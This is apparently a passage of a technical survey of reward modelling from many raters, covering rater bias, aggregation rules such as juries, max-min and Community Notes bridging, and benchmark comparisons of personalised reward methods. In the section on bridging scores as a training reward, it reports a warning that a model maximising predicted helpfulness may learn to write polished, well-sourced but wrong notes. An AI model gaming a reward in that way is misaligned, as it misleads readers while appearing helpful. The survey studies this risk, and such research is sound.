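In every row, the first rater's bias is 1 higher than the second's. But length could be worth nothing, with both raters overvaluing it, or 2 points, with both undervaluing it. Raising the feature's value and lowering every rater's bias by the same amount changes no prediction, so more labels can't determine which row is correct. The convention that rater-specific components average to zero selects the row in which length is worth 1, by counting the raters' average bias as quality.

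The theorem also requires that raters be connected through the pairs they judged. Two raters are linked if they both judged at least one pair in which only one response has the feature, and these links must connect all the raters, directly or through others. MultiPref, with four raters on every pair, satisfies this. PRISM's raters hardly ever judged the same pair, so the labels alone don't even determine the differences between their biases. A reward model can still estimate these differences, but the estimates depend on the assumption that what it learns from one person's prompts carries over to another's.

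The choice of row greatly affects the policy. A reward gap of c multiplies the odds in the ideal policy by exp(c / τ), so when τ is 0.1, the gap between a value of 0 and a value of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

Something other than the preference labels has to set how often the model produces the feature. By default, BA-DPO uses the rate of the reference policy, the model before preference training, so the trained policy produces the feature about as often as before. This is sensible if the original rate was acceptable, but it preserves any bias the model already had and discards the raters' overall preference for or against the feature, even when they were right.

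Developers can instead set a target rate, such as a woman's name in half of all signatures. Ferrara and colleagues search for the feature value that produces this rate, then hold the feature at that value. A target is easy to state for names, but answers have no obvious correct length. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice between a reference and a target "a normative decision".

The third suggestion is to collect a small set of labels from people known to be unbiased. If they chose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time, length would be worth 0.5, and the biases in the example would be 1 and 0. With 400 trusted labels, the standard error of that value is about 0.1. When τ is 0.1, an error of that size changes the odds in the policy by a factor of 2.7. Someone also has to establish that the trusted raters are unbiased. Agreement among them would not be evidence of this,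 since raters who share a bias also agree. Questions with checkable answers provide better evidence.

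## Choosing one reward from many raters

A rater-conditioned reward model needs a specified rater each time it scores a response. If a product serves one known person, developers can enter that person's embedding. If they want a single policy for everybody, they must decide whose reward to use. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, that a claim to represent people's preferences must state whose preferences define success.

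Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to camp A and 20 to camp B. Three responses to a prompt are worth the following to them:

| Response | Worth to each rater in camp A | Worth to each rater in camp B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | −1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1.3 | 1.3 |

R contains an error that nobody notices. A careful rater would notice it and mark R down. Several ways of combining the raters give these results:

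| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the 100 raters | 1.4 | 1 | 1.3 | P |
| Chance of beating a random rival, as in a pooled reward | 58% | 41% | 51% | P |
| Jury of ten from camp A and two from camp B | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 | P |
| Jury of six from each camp | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | R |
| Reward of the worst-off camp | −1 | 1 | 1.3 | R |
| Intercept, with the camps coded +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | R |

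The intercept is the part of the reward that doesn't depend on a rater's camp. Every rule ranks R above Q, because nothing in the labels reveals the error. The rules differ only in how they rank P, which the camps disagree about.

### Averages, defaults and experts

Averaging rewards assumes that a point of reward is worth the same to everybody. Because the average reflects how strongly people feel, it can protect a small group from serious harm. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of raters slightly prefer one response to another, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The other 10% find the first response offensive and give it −10, but also give the second 0.5. The average is −0.1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second. A pooled reward would favour the first, because a randomly drawn rater picks it 56% of the time.

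The average also depends on who the raters are. If camp B made up 40% of the users, P's average over users would be 0.8, and R would win. Developers can reweight the camps if they know what share of users each camp makes up. Halpern and colleagues say a reward model has to generalise from sampled raters to the wider population, as well as to new prompts and new responses.

Raters may exaggerate if they know that an average will decide the outcome. If camp B's choices implied that P was worth −2 to them, P's average would drop to 1.2, below R's. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by letting raters report a probability for each answer and charging them amounts designed to make honest reporting their best strategy.

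A model can predict the average preference accurately even when the rewards behind it are wrong. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, one group prefers an option 80% of the time and an equally large group prefers it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups still predicts the correct overall rate of 50%. Any rule that treats the groups separately would then serve the wrong people.

Some models have a default rater that requires no labels from the user. Personalized RLHF uses a generic embedding trained partly on labels with the rater's identity withheld, so it behaves more like a pooled reward than an average of personal ones. Variational Preference Learning uses the prior mean of its latent variable, z = 0. Developers who use either default are still choosing how to weigh the raters.

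Another option is to enter the embedding of a named expert. This gives the policy the expert's tastes along with their knowledge. An expert who noticed the error in R would choose P if they otherwise shared camp A's preferences, and Q if they shared camp B's. The model also has to predict what the expert would think of responses they have never seen, using features learned mostly from other people. If nobody else's choices depended on factual errors, those features may not capture such errors, in which case the simulated expert would miss mistakes that the real one would catch.

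### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets developers explicitly choose a panel of raters. Its dataset for detecting toxic comments has 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters. Five people rated each comment from 0 to 4, and they disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all.

The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve, by characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. A network predicts each juror's rating from three embeddings, which represent the comment, the individual juror and the groups the juror belongs to. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. Using the median reduces the effect of large prediction errors for a few jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective against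 systematic errors that affect most jurors.

Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's own mix of raters would have produced. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, but the experiment can't show that the new classifications were better, because toxicity has no standard independent of people's judgments. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicts the same rating for everybody.

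When applied to rewards, a jury is a weighted average whose weights someone chose deliberately. In the camp example, giving camp A nine of the twelve seats puts P at 1.25, just below R, while giving it ten raises P to 1.5, above R. The researchers' software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision, so a developer could discover that the decision depended on one seat.

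The jury's makeup can also depend on the topic. Gordon and colleagues describe a site that gives women more seats for comments on articles about women's issues. A reward model could similarly give doctors more seats on medical prompts, which would make use of raters who are careful only about some topics.

### Protecting the worst-off type

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, follow the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. They look for the policy π that maximises

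minᵤ (average reward of type u under π) − τ · KL(π, π₀),

where the second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Their algorithm first sorts raters into types with expectation-maximization and fits a reward to each type. It then repeatedly finds the type with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that type's reward. Since the average runs over prompts, a type can lose on one prompt if it does well enough on others.

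Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about positivity, so the same reviews could satisfy both groups.

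A second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, and GPT-4 in the role of the raters. For each of three pairs of groups, the table gives the first and second group's win rates against the original model:

| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 | Single reward, 1 to 1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
| Second pair | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
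| Third pair | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

The smaller group did much better under max-min than under a single reward trained on ten times as many raters from the other group. However, the max-min runs appear to have learned their rewards from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. For the second and third pairs, balancing the raters accounts for most of the smaller group's gain. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

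*MPO* (2025) proposes an alternative to max-min training that needs less compute. It notes that competing objectives can make max-min training unstable and that training several reward models is computationally demanding. Max-min also does not account for how many people belong to each type. In the camp example, it would reject P even if camp B had one member and camp A had a million.

### Which rules the labels support

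Max-min compares the levels of different camps' rewards, but labels don't determine those levels. In the example, adding 3 to all of camp B's rewards makes them 2 for P, 4 for Q and 4.3 for R without changing any of the predicted choices. But the worst-off camp now gets 2 from P, 1 from Q and 1.3 from R, so max-min picks P instead of R. The average reward rises by 0.6 for every response, so P still has the highest average.

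Shirali and colleagues prove this as a theorem. In their setup, a rule f combines the types' rewards for a response into one score. If f must rank the responses in the same order for every set of rewards that fits the labels, then under weak conditions, such as continuity, f must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant.

The proof starts from the freedom to add a constant. Let the vectors **r**₁ and **r**₂ contain the types' rewards for two responses, and let **c** contain an arbitrary constant for each type. The labels are equally consistent with **r**₁ + **c** and **r**₂ + **c**, so the ranking can't depend on **c**. If the possible rewards cover a wide enough range, this requires

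f(**r**₂ + **c**) − f(**r**₁ + **c**) = ψ(**r**₂ − **r**₁)

for some function ψ. Setting **c** to −**r**₁ shows that f equals ψ plus a constant. Substituting this back gives ψ(**a** + **b**) = ψ(**a**) + ψ(**b**), and the only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. (An increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, would also keep the order fixed, but it ranks the responses in the same way as the sum.)

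The theorem rules out max-min on raw rewards. It allows developers to average rewards across raters, average them across any jury, or use a named expert's reward alone, but it doesn't determine which is best. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They call the choice a social and policy question.

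A footnote by Shirali and colleagues suggests a good defense of max-min. The theorem covers only rules that score a response from the rewards of that response alone. It doesn't cover the Borda count, which compares each response with its rivals and so cancels the unknown constants. Max-min can also cancel them by measuring each camp's gain over the starting policy. If that policy produces P, Q and R equally often, camp A's average reward is 1.43 and camp B's is 0.43. The worst-off camp then falls below its average by 1.43 with P, 0.43 with Q and 0.13 with R, so max-min picks R. Adding a constant to either camp's rewards doesn't change this choice.

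However, this version's choice depends on the starting policy. If that policy always produces P, switching to R lowers camp A's reward by 0.7, so max-min keeps P.

Developers can also collect judgments whose levels can be compared across groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), on dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a rule that ranks statements by the lowest rate of agreement in any group. The paper applies this rule to votes, so it doesn't need reward levels, since 60% agreement means the same thing in both groups. The theorem therefore limits what max-min can do with pairwise labels, but it isn't a reason to reject protecting the worst-off.

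### What viewpoint does not explain

Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, lets users of the social network X attach notes to posts they consider misleading. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Birdwatch*. Its purpose is to find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging. The model is

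predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor.

Here μ is the general tendency to give high ratings, and the rater intercept is one person's leniency. The model learns the factors, which are positions on a line, from the ratings, without any information about politics. The product of the rater's and note's factors is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the part of the note's ratings that the other terms don't explain, and the system ranks notes by it. In the original version, X displayed a note if its intercept reached 0.40.

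With camp A at +1 and camp B at −1, response P has an intercept of 0.5 and a factor of 1.5, which gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for camp A and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 for camp B. Q and R have factors of zero, so their intercepts are 1 and 1.3.

The ratings alone are often not enough to tell whether a note is good or merely popular with one side. In these cases, the result depends on regularization, a penalty on large parameters. Training minimizes the squared prediction errors plus 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor, so it penalizes an intercept five times as heavily as a factor of the same size.

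A note needs support from both camps to get a high intercept. Suppose that only camp A has rated a note, and its members rate it 0.6 higher than μ and their leniency would predict. The intercept and the factor must then sum to about 0.6, but the ratings don't determine the split. The penalty is smallest when the factor is five times the intercept, which gives an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5. With equal penalties, the intercept would be 0.3. If camp B then also rates the note 0.6 higher than expected, the intercept minus the factor must be about 0.6 too, so the factor drops to zero and the intercept rises to 0.6.

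*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) examines side effects of this design. The penalty on intercepts works as if every note started with about nine imaginary neutral ratings. A note whose real ratings support an intercept of 0.5 therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while one whose ratings support 0.8 needs nine. Another positive rating from someone on the note's own side can even lower its intercept, because the model attributes more of the support to viewpoint. A reward built this way would measure both how good a response was and how many people had rated it.

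The original system also excluded raters unless at least 66% of their eligible ratings matched its provisional verdicts. Together with similar rules for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters. The filter excludes careless and hostile raters, but it would also exclude someone who often catches errors others miss.

Bridging only corrects for disagreements that its factors can represent. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X displayed 71.5% of those near the centre of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Some of the notes furthest from the centre may have been worse, but a model with one axis loses the information that people at one end of the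 second axis support them.

### Why zero is not an unbiased person

A note's intercept is the model's prediction for a rater of average leniency whose factor is zero. Andreou and Sirivianos call zero the "neutral midpoint", but a rater at zero isn't necessarily free of political bias, because the ratings don't determine where zero is. If you add a constant c to every rater's factor and subtract c times each note's factor from that note's intercept, every prediction stays the same.

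In the camp example, the camps could be placed at 0.4 and −1.6 instead of +1 and −1, which keeps them the same distance apart. P still has a factor of 1.5, but its intercept becomes 1.4, since 1.4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2 and 1.4 − 1.6 × 1.5 = −1. The intercepts of Q and R stay the same because their factors are zero. The intercept rule now picks P instead of R, although no rater's preferences have changed.

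The new zero is the average of the 100 raters' factors, so P's intercept matches its average reward. Placing zero halfway between the camps gives each camp equal weight, so each member of camp B counts four times as much as a member of camp A. In Community Notes, the penalties set the position of zero. The penalty on rater factors pulls it toward the average rater, and the penalty on intercepts pulls it toward wherever the notes' intercepts are smallest, so its position depends on who joins and which notes they write.

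In Variational Preference Learning, shifting every rater's latent variable z and adjusting the reward model to match also leaves all predictions unchanged. The prior is centred at zero, so the penalty for departing from it is smallest when the raters' values average zero. If the reward changes linearly with z, the reward at z = 0 is then the average over the training raters. If it doesn't, z = 0 may lie in a gap between two groups, where no rater's labels constrain the reward. If the model has stopped using z, z = 0 gives the pooled reward.

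Zero does not represent an unbiased person in any of these cases, because the reward at zero still reflects any bias that all the raters share.

### Are notes with high intercepts accurate?

In a survey testing whether notes inform people, Wojcik and colleagues, who developed Community Notes, showed some Twitter users a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. Notes that the algorithm selected made people 26% less likely to agree with the post. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41%, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Republicans also found the notes the algorithm chose about 10 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by the baseline methods, and Democrats about 3 points. These results show that the notes were persuasive and broadly acceptable, but persuasive false notes could have produced the same results.

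Some studies check accuracy more directly. Laprevotte cites one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. This doesn't show that the intercept was responsible, since the rejected notes might have been accurate too. *Fact-check?* (2026) compares posts that users had asked the AI model Grok to check. Among posts on which somebody had written a critical note, X displayed a note on 27.5% of those Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true.

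The system therefore favours corrections of false posts, but not by a wide margin. Of the notes that X displayed on true posts, 37.4% dealt with framing, context or details without disputing the main claim, so not every such note is a mistake. Grok also makes mistakes.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) examines the February 2022 switch from a supermajority rule to bridging. It reports that independent evaluators scored notes from after the switch as more helpful on average. Other things may have changed in the same period, including who was writing the notes.

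Accurate notes can also fail to get a high intercept. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect verifiable but contentious claims. If one camp refuses to accept a true statement, the model scores the statement as partisan. Manipulation can have a similar effect. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates notes whose true helpfulness is known, so that wrong decisions can be counted, and finds that the algorithm is sensitive to biased raters. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

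A high intercept is some evidence that a note is accurate, especially on medical questions with a clear answer, but a low intercept is weak evidence that a note is inaccurate.

### Bridging scores as a training reward

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of the Community Notes team, propose training language models on these scores, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a note, calculate the intercept those ratings imply, and use it as the reward.

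Li and colleagues warn that a model that maximises predicted helpfulness may learn to write polished, well-sourced notes that are wrong, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding novelty, which addresses blandness but not accuracy. To improve accuracy, they propose tools that help raters check claims, such as one AI model arguing against a note while another defends it.

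The later work that comes closest to this proposal doesn't train on an intercept. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for its method but takes its preferences from citations, which measure a paper's popularity with other researchers and aren't corrected for viewpoint. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) submitted notes by a language model to the live system and used the resulting scores only for evaluation. The system rejected 1.1% of the model's notes and 4.1% of human ones, and the average scores were similar. X displayed a larger share of the human notes, but the model's notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. A model trained on live scores would therefore partly learn to submit notes early. Li and colleagues' method could instead predict the intercept that a note would earn after many ratings, which would avoid this problem.

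*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing a few opinions to represent a discussion, and finds that bridging selects the most consensual opinions but can miss minority views. That may be acceptable for a factual correction, but for a policy that answers questions about ethics, it would mean avoiding any position that only one side holds.

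### When the shared part resembles a careful rater's view

Averaging works well when raters' errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction. If each of 100 raters misjudges a response by about 1 point at random, their average is off by only about 0.1 points.

Missing a flaw is a different kind of error because it always makes a response look better than it is. Suppose ten of the 100 raters notice the error in R and value R at −3. R's average is then 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.87, which is below Q's. A pooled reward would still favour R over Q, because a randomly drawn rater picks R 52% of the time. Keeping track of the raters lets the strong objections of ten careful people outweigh the mild preference of the other 90 for R. A method that distrusts anyone who disagrees with the rest would lose this advantage.

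Rater identities help to recover careful judgments only if some raters are consistently more careful than others. In this example, the same ten people always notice. If every rater instead checked one response in ten, each rater's own labels would favour R over Q 52% of the time. Each personal reward would then put R ahead by 0.08, and so would their average.

Opposed biases can also cancel out. Suppose P is really worth 0.5 to everybody, but camp A overrates it by 1.5 because it flatters their side, and camp B underrates it by 1.5. The midpoint between the camps is then 0.5, the correct value, while the average over the 100 raters is 0.9 too high. This is the best case for bridging, and some evidence suggests that it occurs. Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which the ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline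 true.

The midpoint equals P's true value only if the biases are equally large. If camp B underrated P by only 0.5, the midpoint would be 1, twice P's true value. The camps may also want different things, in which case P really is worth 2 to one and −1 to the other, though the labels look the same as if both camps were biased. The midpoint is then a compromise that gives the camps equal weight, and no careful rater from either camp would agree with it.

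Where neither condition holds, the shared part is only what the recruited raters have in common, and recruitment can make that overlap narrower than it looks. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of raters supplies most of the ratings in Community Notes. Laprevotte checked additional notes with raters sampled from the wider population, which helps to show whether the regular contributors are typical but can't reveal a mistake that the wider population also makes.

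Evidence from outside the raters' own opinions may help them judge accurately. Raters on Community Notes can follow a note's links, and *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) finds a link to a professional fact-checker in 7% of notes rated helpful and 1% of notes rated unhelpful. Some of the crowd's accuracy may therefore come from professionals whose work the notes cite. Raters who compare two chatbot answers often have no such source to check.

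Developers can use questions with known answers as an anchor for choosing the rater input z. They can pick the value at which the reward most often ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, instead of setting z to zero. This would find the careful raters, if there were any. If nobody in the training data noticed errors like the one in R, no value of z would lower R's reward, and the developers would need new labels from people who had checked the facts.

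## What rater conditioning gains and costs in tests

Researchers can test a rater-conditioned reward model by measuring how often it correctly predicts a rater's next label, or how often it agrees with a judgment that doesn't depend on the rater, such as an expert's verdict or a verified answer. Papers often don't distinguish these measures, although conditioning can raise one and lower the other.

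Suppose a rater picks the correct answer in 70% of factual comparisons and makes the same kinds of confident mistake in the other 30%. A pooled reward model puts the correct answer first in 90% of the comparisons, and the rater also gets the remaining 10% wrong. The pooled model then predicts 80% of the rater's labels: the 70% that both get right and the 10% that both get wrong. A model conditioned on this rater could learn the mistakes and predict every label, a gain of 20 points, but it would put the correct answer first only 70% of the time, a loss of 20 points.

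### Eight methods on the same data

Most papers test a new method against a few others on data chosen for that paper. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. Two of them, an existing reward model with no further training and a pooled reward model, don't personalise. Four others are a separate model per rater, a rater ID in the prompt, Personalized RLHF and Variational Preference Learning (VPL). The seventh retrieves the rater's choices on the three most similar prompts and shows them to a language model. The eighth, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), trains a small transformer across many raters to predict a rater's choices from a few examples.

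For PersonalLLM, eight public reward models played the raters. For Reddit TL;DR, Dong and colleagues used the five people who had supplied the most labels. The third dataset, P-SOUPS, has six simulated raters with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The table gives the accuracy of each method at predicting the raters' choices, with the largest training set for each dataset:

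| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled reward | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Rater ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Retrieved examples | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Separate model per rater | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Personalized RLHF | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Personalized RLHF beat putting a rater ID in the prompt by 36 points on P-SOUPS. Adding the ID rarely helped, which supports the concern that language models struggle to learn what an arbitrary label implies about a person. Personalized RLHF also beat separate models for each rater by 6 points on both P-SOUPS and TL;DR and by 2 on PersonalLLM, so sharing most of the model helps even when each rater has supplied many labels.

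The differences are much smaller on TL;DR, the only dataset with human raters. Only Personalized RLHF beat the existing reward model, which was not trained on these raters' labels, and it did so by 3 points.

The ranking of methods also changes for new raters. With 30 labels from a new PersonalLLM rater, GPO reached 83% accuracy, close to the 85% of separate models trained on each rater's full data. The pooled reward model reached 74%, and fine-tuning it on the new rater's labels lowered that to 71%. But GPO did no better than chance on P-SOUPS, where the raters conflict most.

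### How much room real raters leave

Dong and colleagues attribute these results to how much room each dataset leaves for personalisation. Conditioning can help only where raters disagree, and only to the extent that each rater is consistent.

| | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which at least one rater differs | 87% | 49% | 100% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of raters oppose the majority | 16% | 27% | 98% |
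| Each rater's agreement with the majority | 33–93% | 81–87% | 51–59% |

A reward model that always matched the majority would predict 81–87% of each TL;DR rater's choices. Conditioning could add at most 13–19 points, and some of those reflect inconsistency that no model can predict. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 90%. If raters would repeat 90% of their choices, even a perfect model of a rater would predict only about 95% of them, so conditioning could add at most 8–14 points.

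The agreement figures overstate how alike these raters are, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people choosing at random would each agree with their majority 69% of the time. The pooled reward's 64% is still far below what it would score by always matching the majority. Most of its errors on these raters probably come from mispredicting the group's preference, and a better pooled reward would fix those without rater IDs.

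Synthetic data remove both limits. In P-SOUPS, simulated raters disagree on nearly every pair by design, so a pooled reward model cannot predict their choices well. They also never contradict themselves, so nothing limits the accuracy of a personal reward model. Large gains on such raters show that a method can recover strong, stable differences, but they are weak evidence of how large the gains would be for people.

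In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that personalised rewards did worse than a pooled reward on PRISM raters who were absent from training. The pooled reward predicted 64.5% of these raters' choices, compared with 62.7% for PReF, 62.5% for PAL, 60.3% for VPL and 60.3% for the better of two versions of LoRe. Small separate models for each rater did no better than chance. Rezk and colleagues used a language model with only half a billion parameters and had to alter PReF, so the methods might do better in their original form. But their pooled figure almost matches the one from the re-run of LoRe. They attribute the better results in earlier papers to code that doesn't reproduce them, missing pooled baselines and datasets that nobody else used.

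Data from real people can also overstate the gains if researchers select the pairs. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from the labels of 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. It kept only prompts that a language model classified as suitable for personalisation, and only pairs on which five model judges strongly disagreed. This is a sensible way to tell methods apart, but the gains on these pairs are larger than a user would notice across ordinary requests.

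### What people made of the results

*PRISM-X* comes closest to testing what developers want to know, because the people who had supplied the labels judged the resulting models. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants returned to compare four models. Two were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on everyone's labels with ordinary DPO and the other trained with Personalized DPO, which gave each participant an embedding. The other two were the standard Llama model and a model whose prompt described the participant.

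Each participant wrote an opening message, picked the best of four anonymous responses, talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the conversations. They did this once each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. The training data hadn't covered emotional wellbeing.

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the standard model and to the model with a description in its prompt. But the embeddings improved only marginally on pooled training. The researchers point out that a pooled model can personalise to some extent without information about who is asking, because people with different preferences ask different things. If people who ask about grief mostly want warmth and people who ask about spreadsheets mostly want brevity, the question already provides much of the information an embedding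 would add. The few labels per person and the two-year gap may also have weakened the embeddings.

The same experiment shows why simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. The researchers had GPT-4o play each participant and repeat the whole procedure. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the right order, but their individual judgments agreed with the real participants' judgments far less than the participants agreed with themselves when they repeated a judgment. The simulated users also raised different topics, resembled one another more than people do and favoured certain screen positions more strongly.

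In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied personalisation through written descriptions of users rather than learned rewards. Language models extracted facts and preferences from real conversations, and five models then used the relevant ones to write personalised responses. Three people judged 54.6% of the personalised responses to be no better than generic ones. These judges weren't the users, so they may have missed some benefits. They may also have been more lenient than the users would be, since a wrong guess about somebody else is easy to overlook.

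Synthetic data understated the problem. The share of extracted attributes that people judged doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. The usual mistake was generalising from too little evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French.

Model judges rated the personalised responses higher than people did. Several open-weight judges gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a user's interests, but these mentions made almost no difference to the human judges. The best model judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the human ratings, and the scores of reward models trained on those ratings correlated with them at about 0.3. Claims of success based on a model judge therefore deserve some suspicion.

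### A benchmark of individual needs

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test of paired responses that should differ only in how well they suit a particular user. Each of the 2,830 questions comes from a different user and is accompanied by that user's earlier questions and a rubric of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. On a scale from 1 to 5, human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 for meeting the rubric and the second kind about 1.5.

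Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best score, 75.9% on lifestyle questions. Like the other general reward models, it had no information about the user, so the score reflects a general sense of what makes a good answer rather than knowledge of individual preferences. Ma and colleagues accept that personal rubrics overlap with what most people want from an answer. Their annotators also rated the rejected responses somewhat less helpful in general (4.3–4.6, compared with 4.9–5.0), so the paired responses differ in helpfulness as well as personal fit.

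When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's rubric, it chose correctly 98–99% of the time. This is a generous upper bound because the same model had written the responses to follow or avoid the rubric, but it still shows that the hard part is working out what the user needs. Adding the user's past questions directly to the input made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn those questions into a predicted rubric restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score.

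Reward models designed for personalisation did no better than the general ones. With Llama 3.1 8B and the user's profile, VPL reached 70.5% on lifestyle questions and PAL reached 56.7%. The test was hard for these models because they were trained on Chatbot Arena and the benchmark contains only one question per user. Ma and colleagues therefore had to adapt methods designed for several labels from each person.

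### From an accurate reward to a useful policy

A reward model is useful only if it leads to better responses. Training a policy for every person is expensive, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which keeps one policy and applies the personal reward while it writes. At each step, every candidate for the next token gets the score

log π(token | text so far) + λ · rₖ(text so far with the token),

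where rₖ is the reward for rater k and λ sets its influence. The policy adds the token with the highest score.

They then measured what they call policy accuracy, which is how often this combined score, added up over a whole response, ranks the response a person preferred above the one they rejected. On a version of TL;DR in which raters differ on one question of style, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between reward accuracy and policy accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. A tau of 0.08 means that the two accuracies put a random pair of methods in the same order 54% of the time, and 0.31 means 66%. On PRISM, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

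Separate models for each rater predicted 77% of TL;DR choices but had a policy accuracy of 50–55%, lower than that of the policy with no reward. LoRe predicted 83% of choices and had a policy accuracy of 81%. The correlations are imprecise because they are based on about eight methods. Policy accuracy was also measured on existing responses, and nobody judged what the policies wrote.

To examine new text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles those researchers had given them. They compared each generated title with the real one by counting shared words:

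| Method, with a policy of seven billion parameters | Accuracy of the reward | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Alternative version of LoRe | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | | 48.9 |

The pooled reward and LoRe differed by almost 20 points in accuracy, but this did not affect the titles. This is a weak test of personalisation, because a title depends far more on the paper than on its author's style. The rejected title in each pair came from a different paper on a similar subject, and a reward model could spot many of the rejected titles without knowing anything about the author.

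Showing the policy a few of the author's earlier choices worked best here, but people in *PRISM-X* preferred fine-tuned models to prompted ones. This may be because the prompts in *PRISM-X* contained demographic facts or a summary of preferences instead of the choices themselves.

The link between accuracy and results is also weak for ordinary reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found that those with similar accuracy can produce quite different policies. Ma and colleagues found a weak link in their own personalised benchmark, where the Spearman rank correlation between six reward models' accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies was 0.26 when the reward was used to pick the best of 16 responses and 0.37 when it was used to train the policy. This is a clear improvement on earlier personalised benchmarks, as they say, but the least accurate of the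 six still produced the second-best policies in both settings.

### Fewer labels per rater, and raters whom pooling ignores

Critics of rater conditioning fear fragmentation, the splitting of one reward into many private ones. Its cost in data is visible in the TL;DR results of Dong and colleagues:

| Training samples | Pooled | Separate models | Personalized RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59% | 56% | 57% |
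| 10,000 | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| 35,000 | 64% | 62% | 68% |

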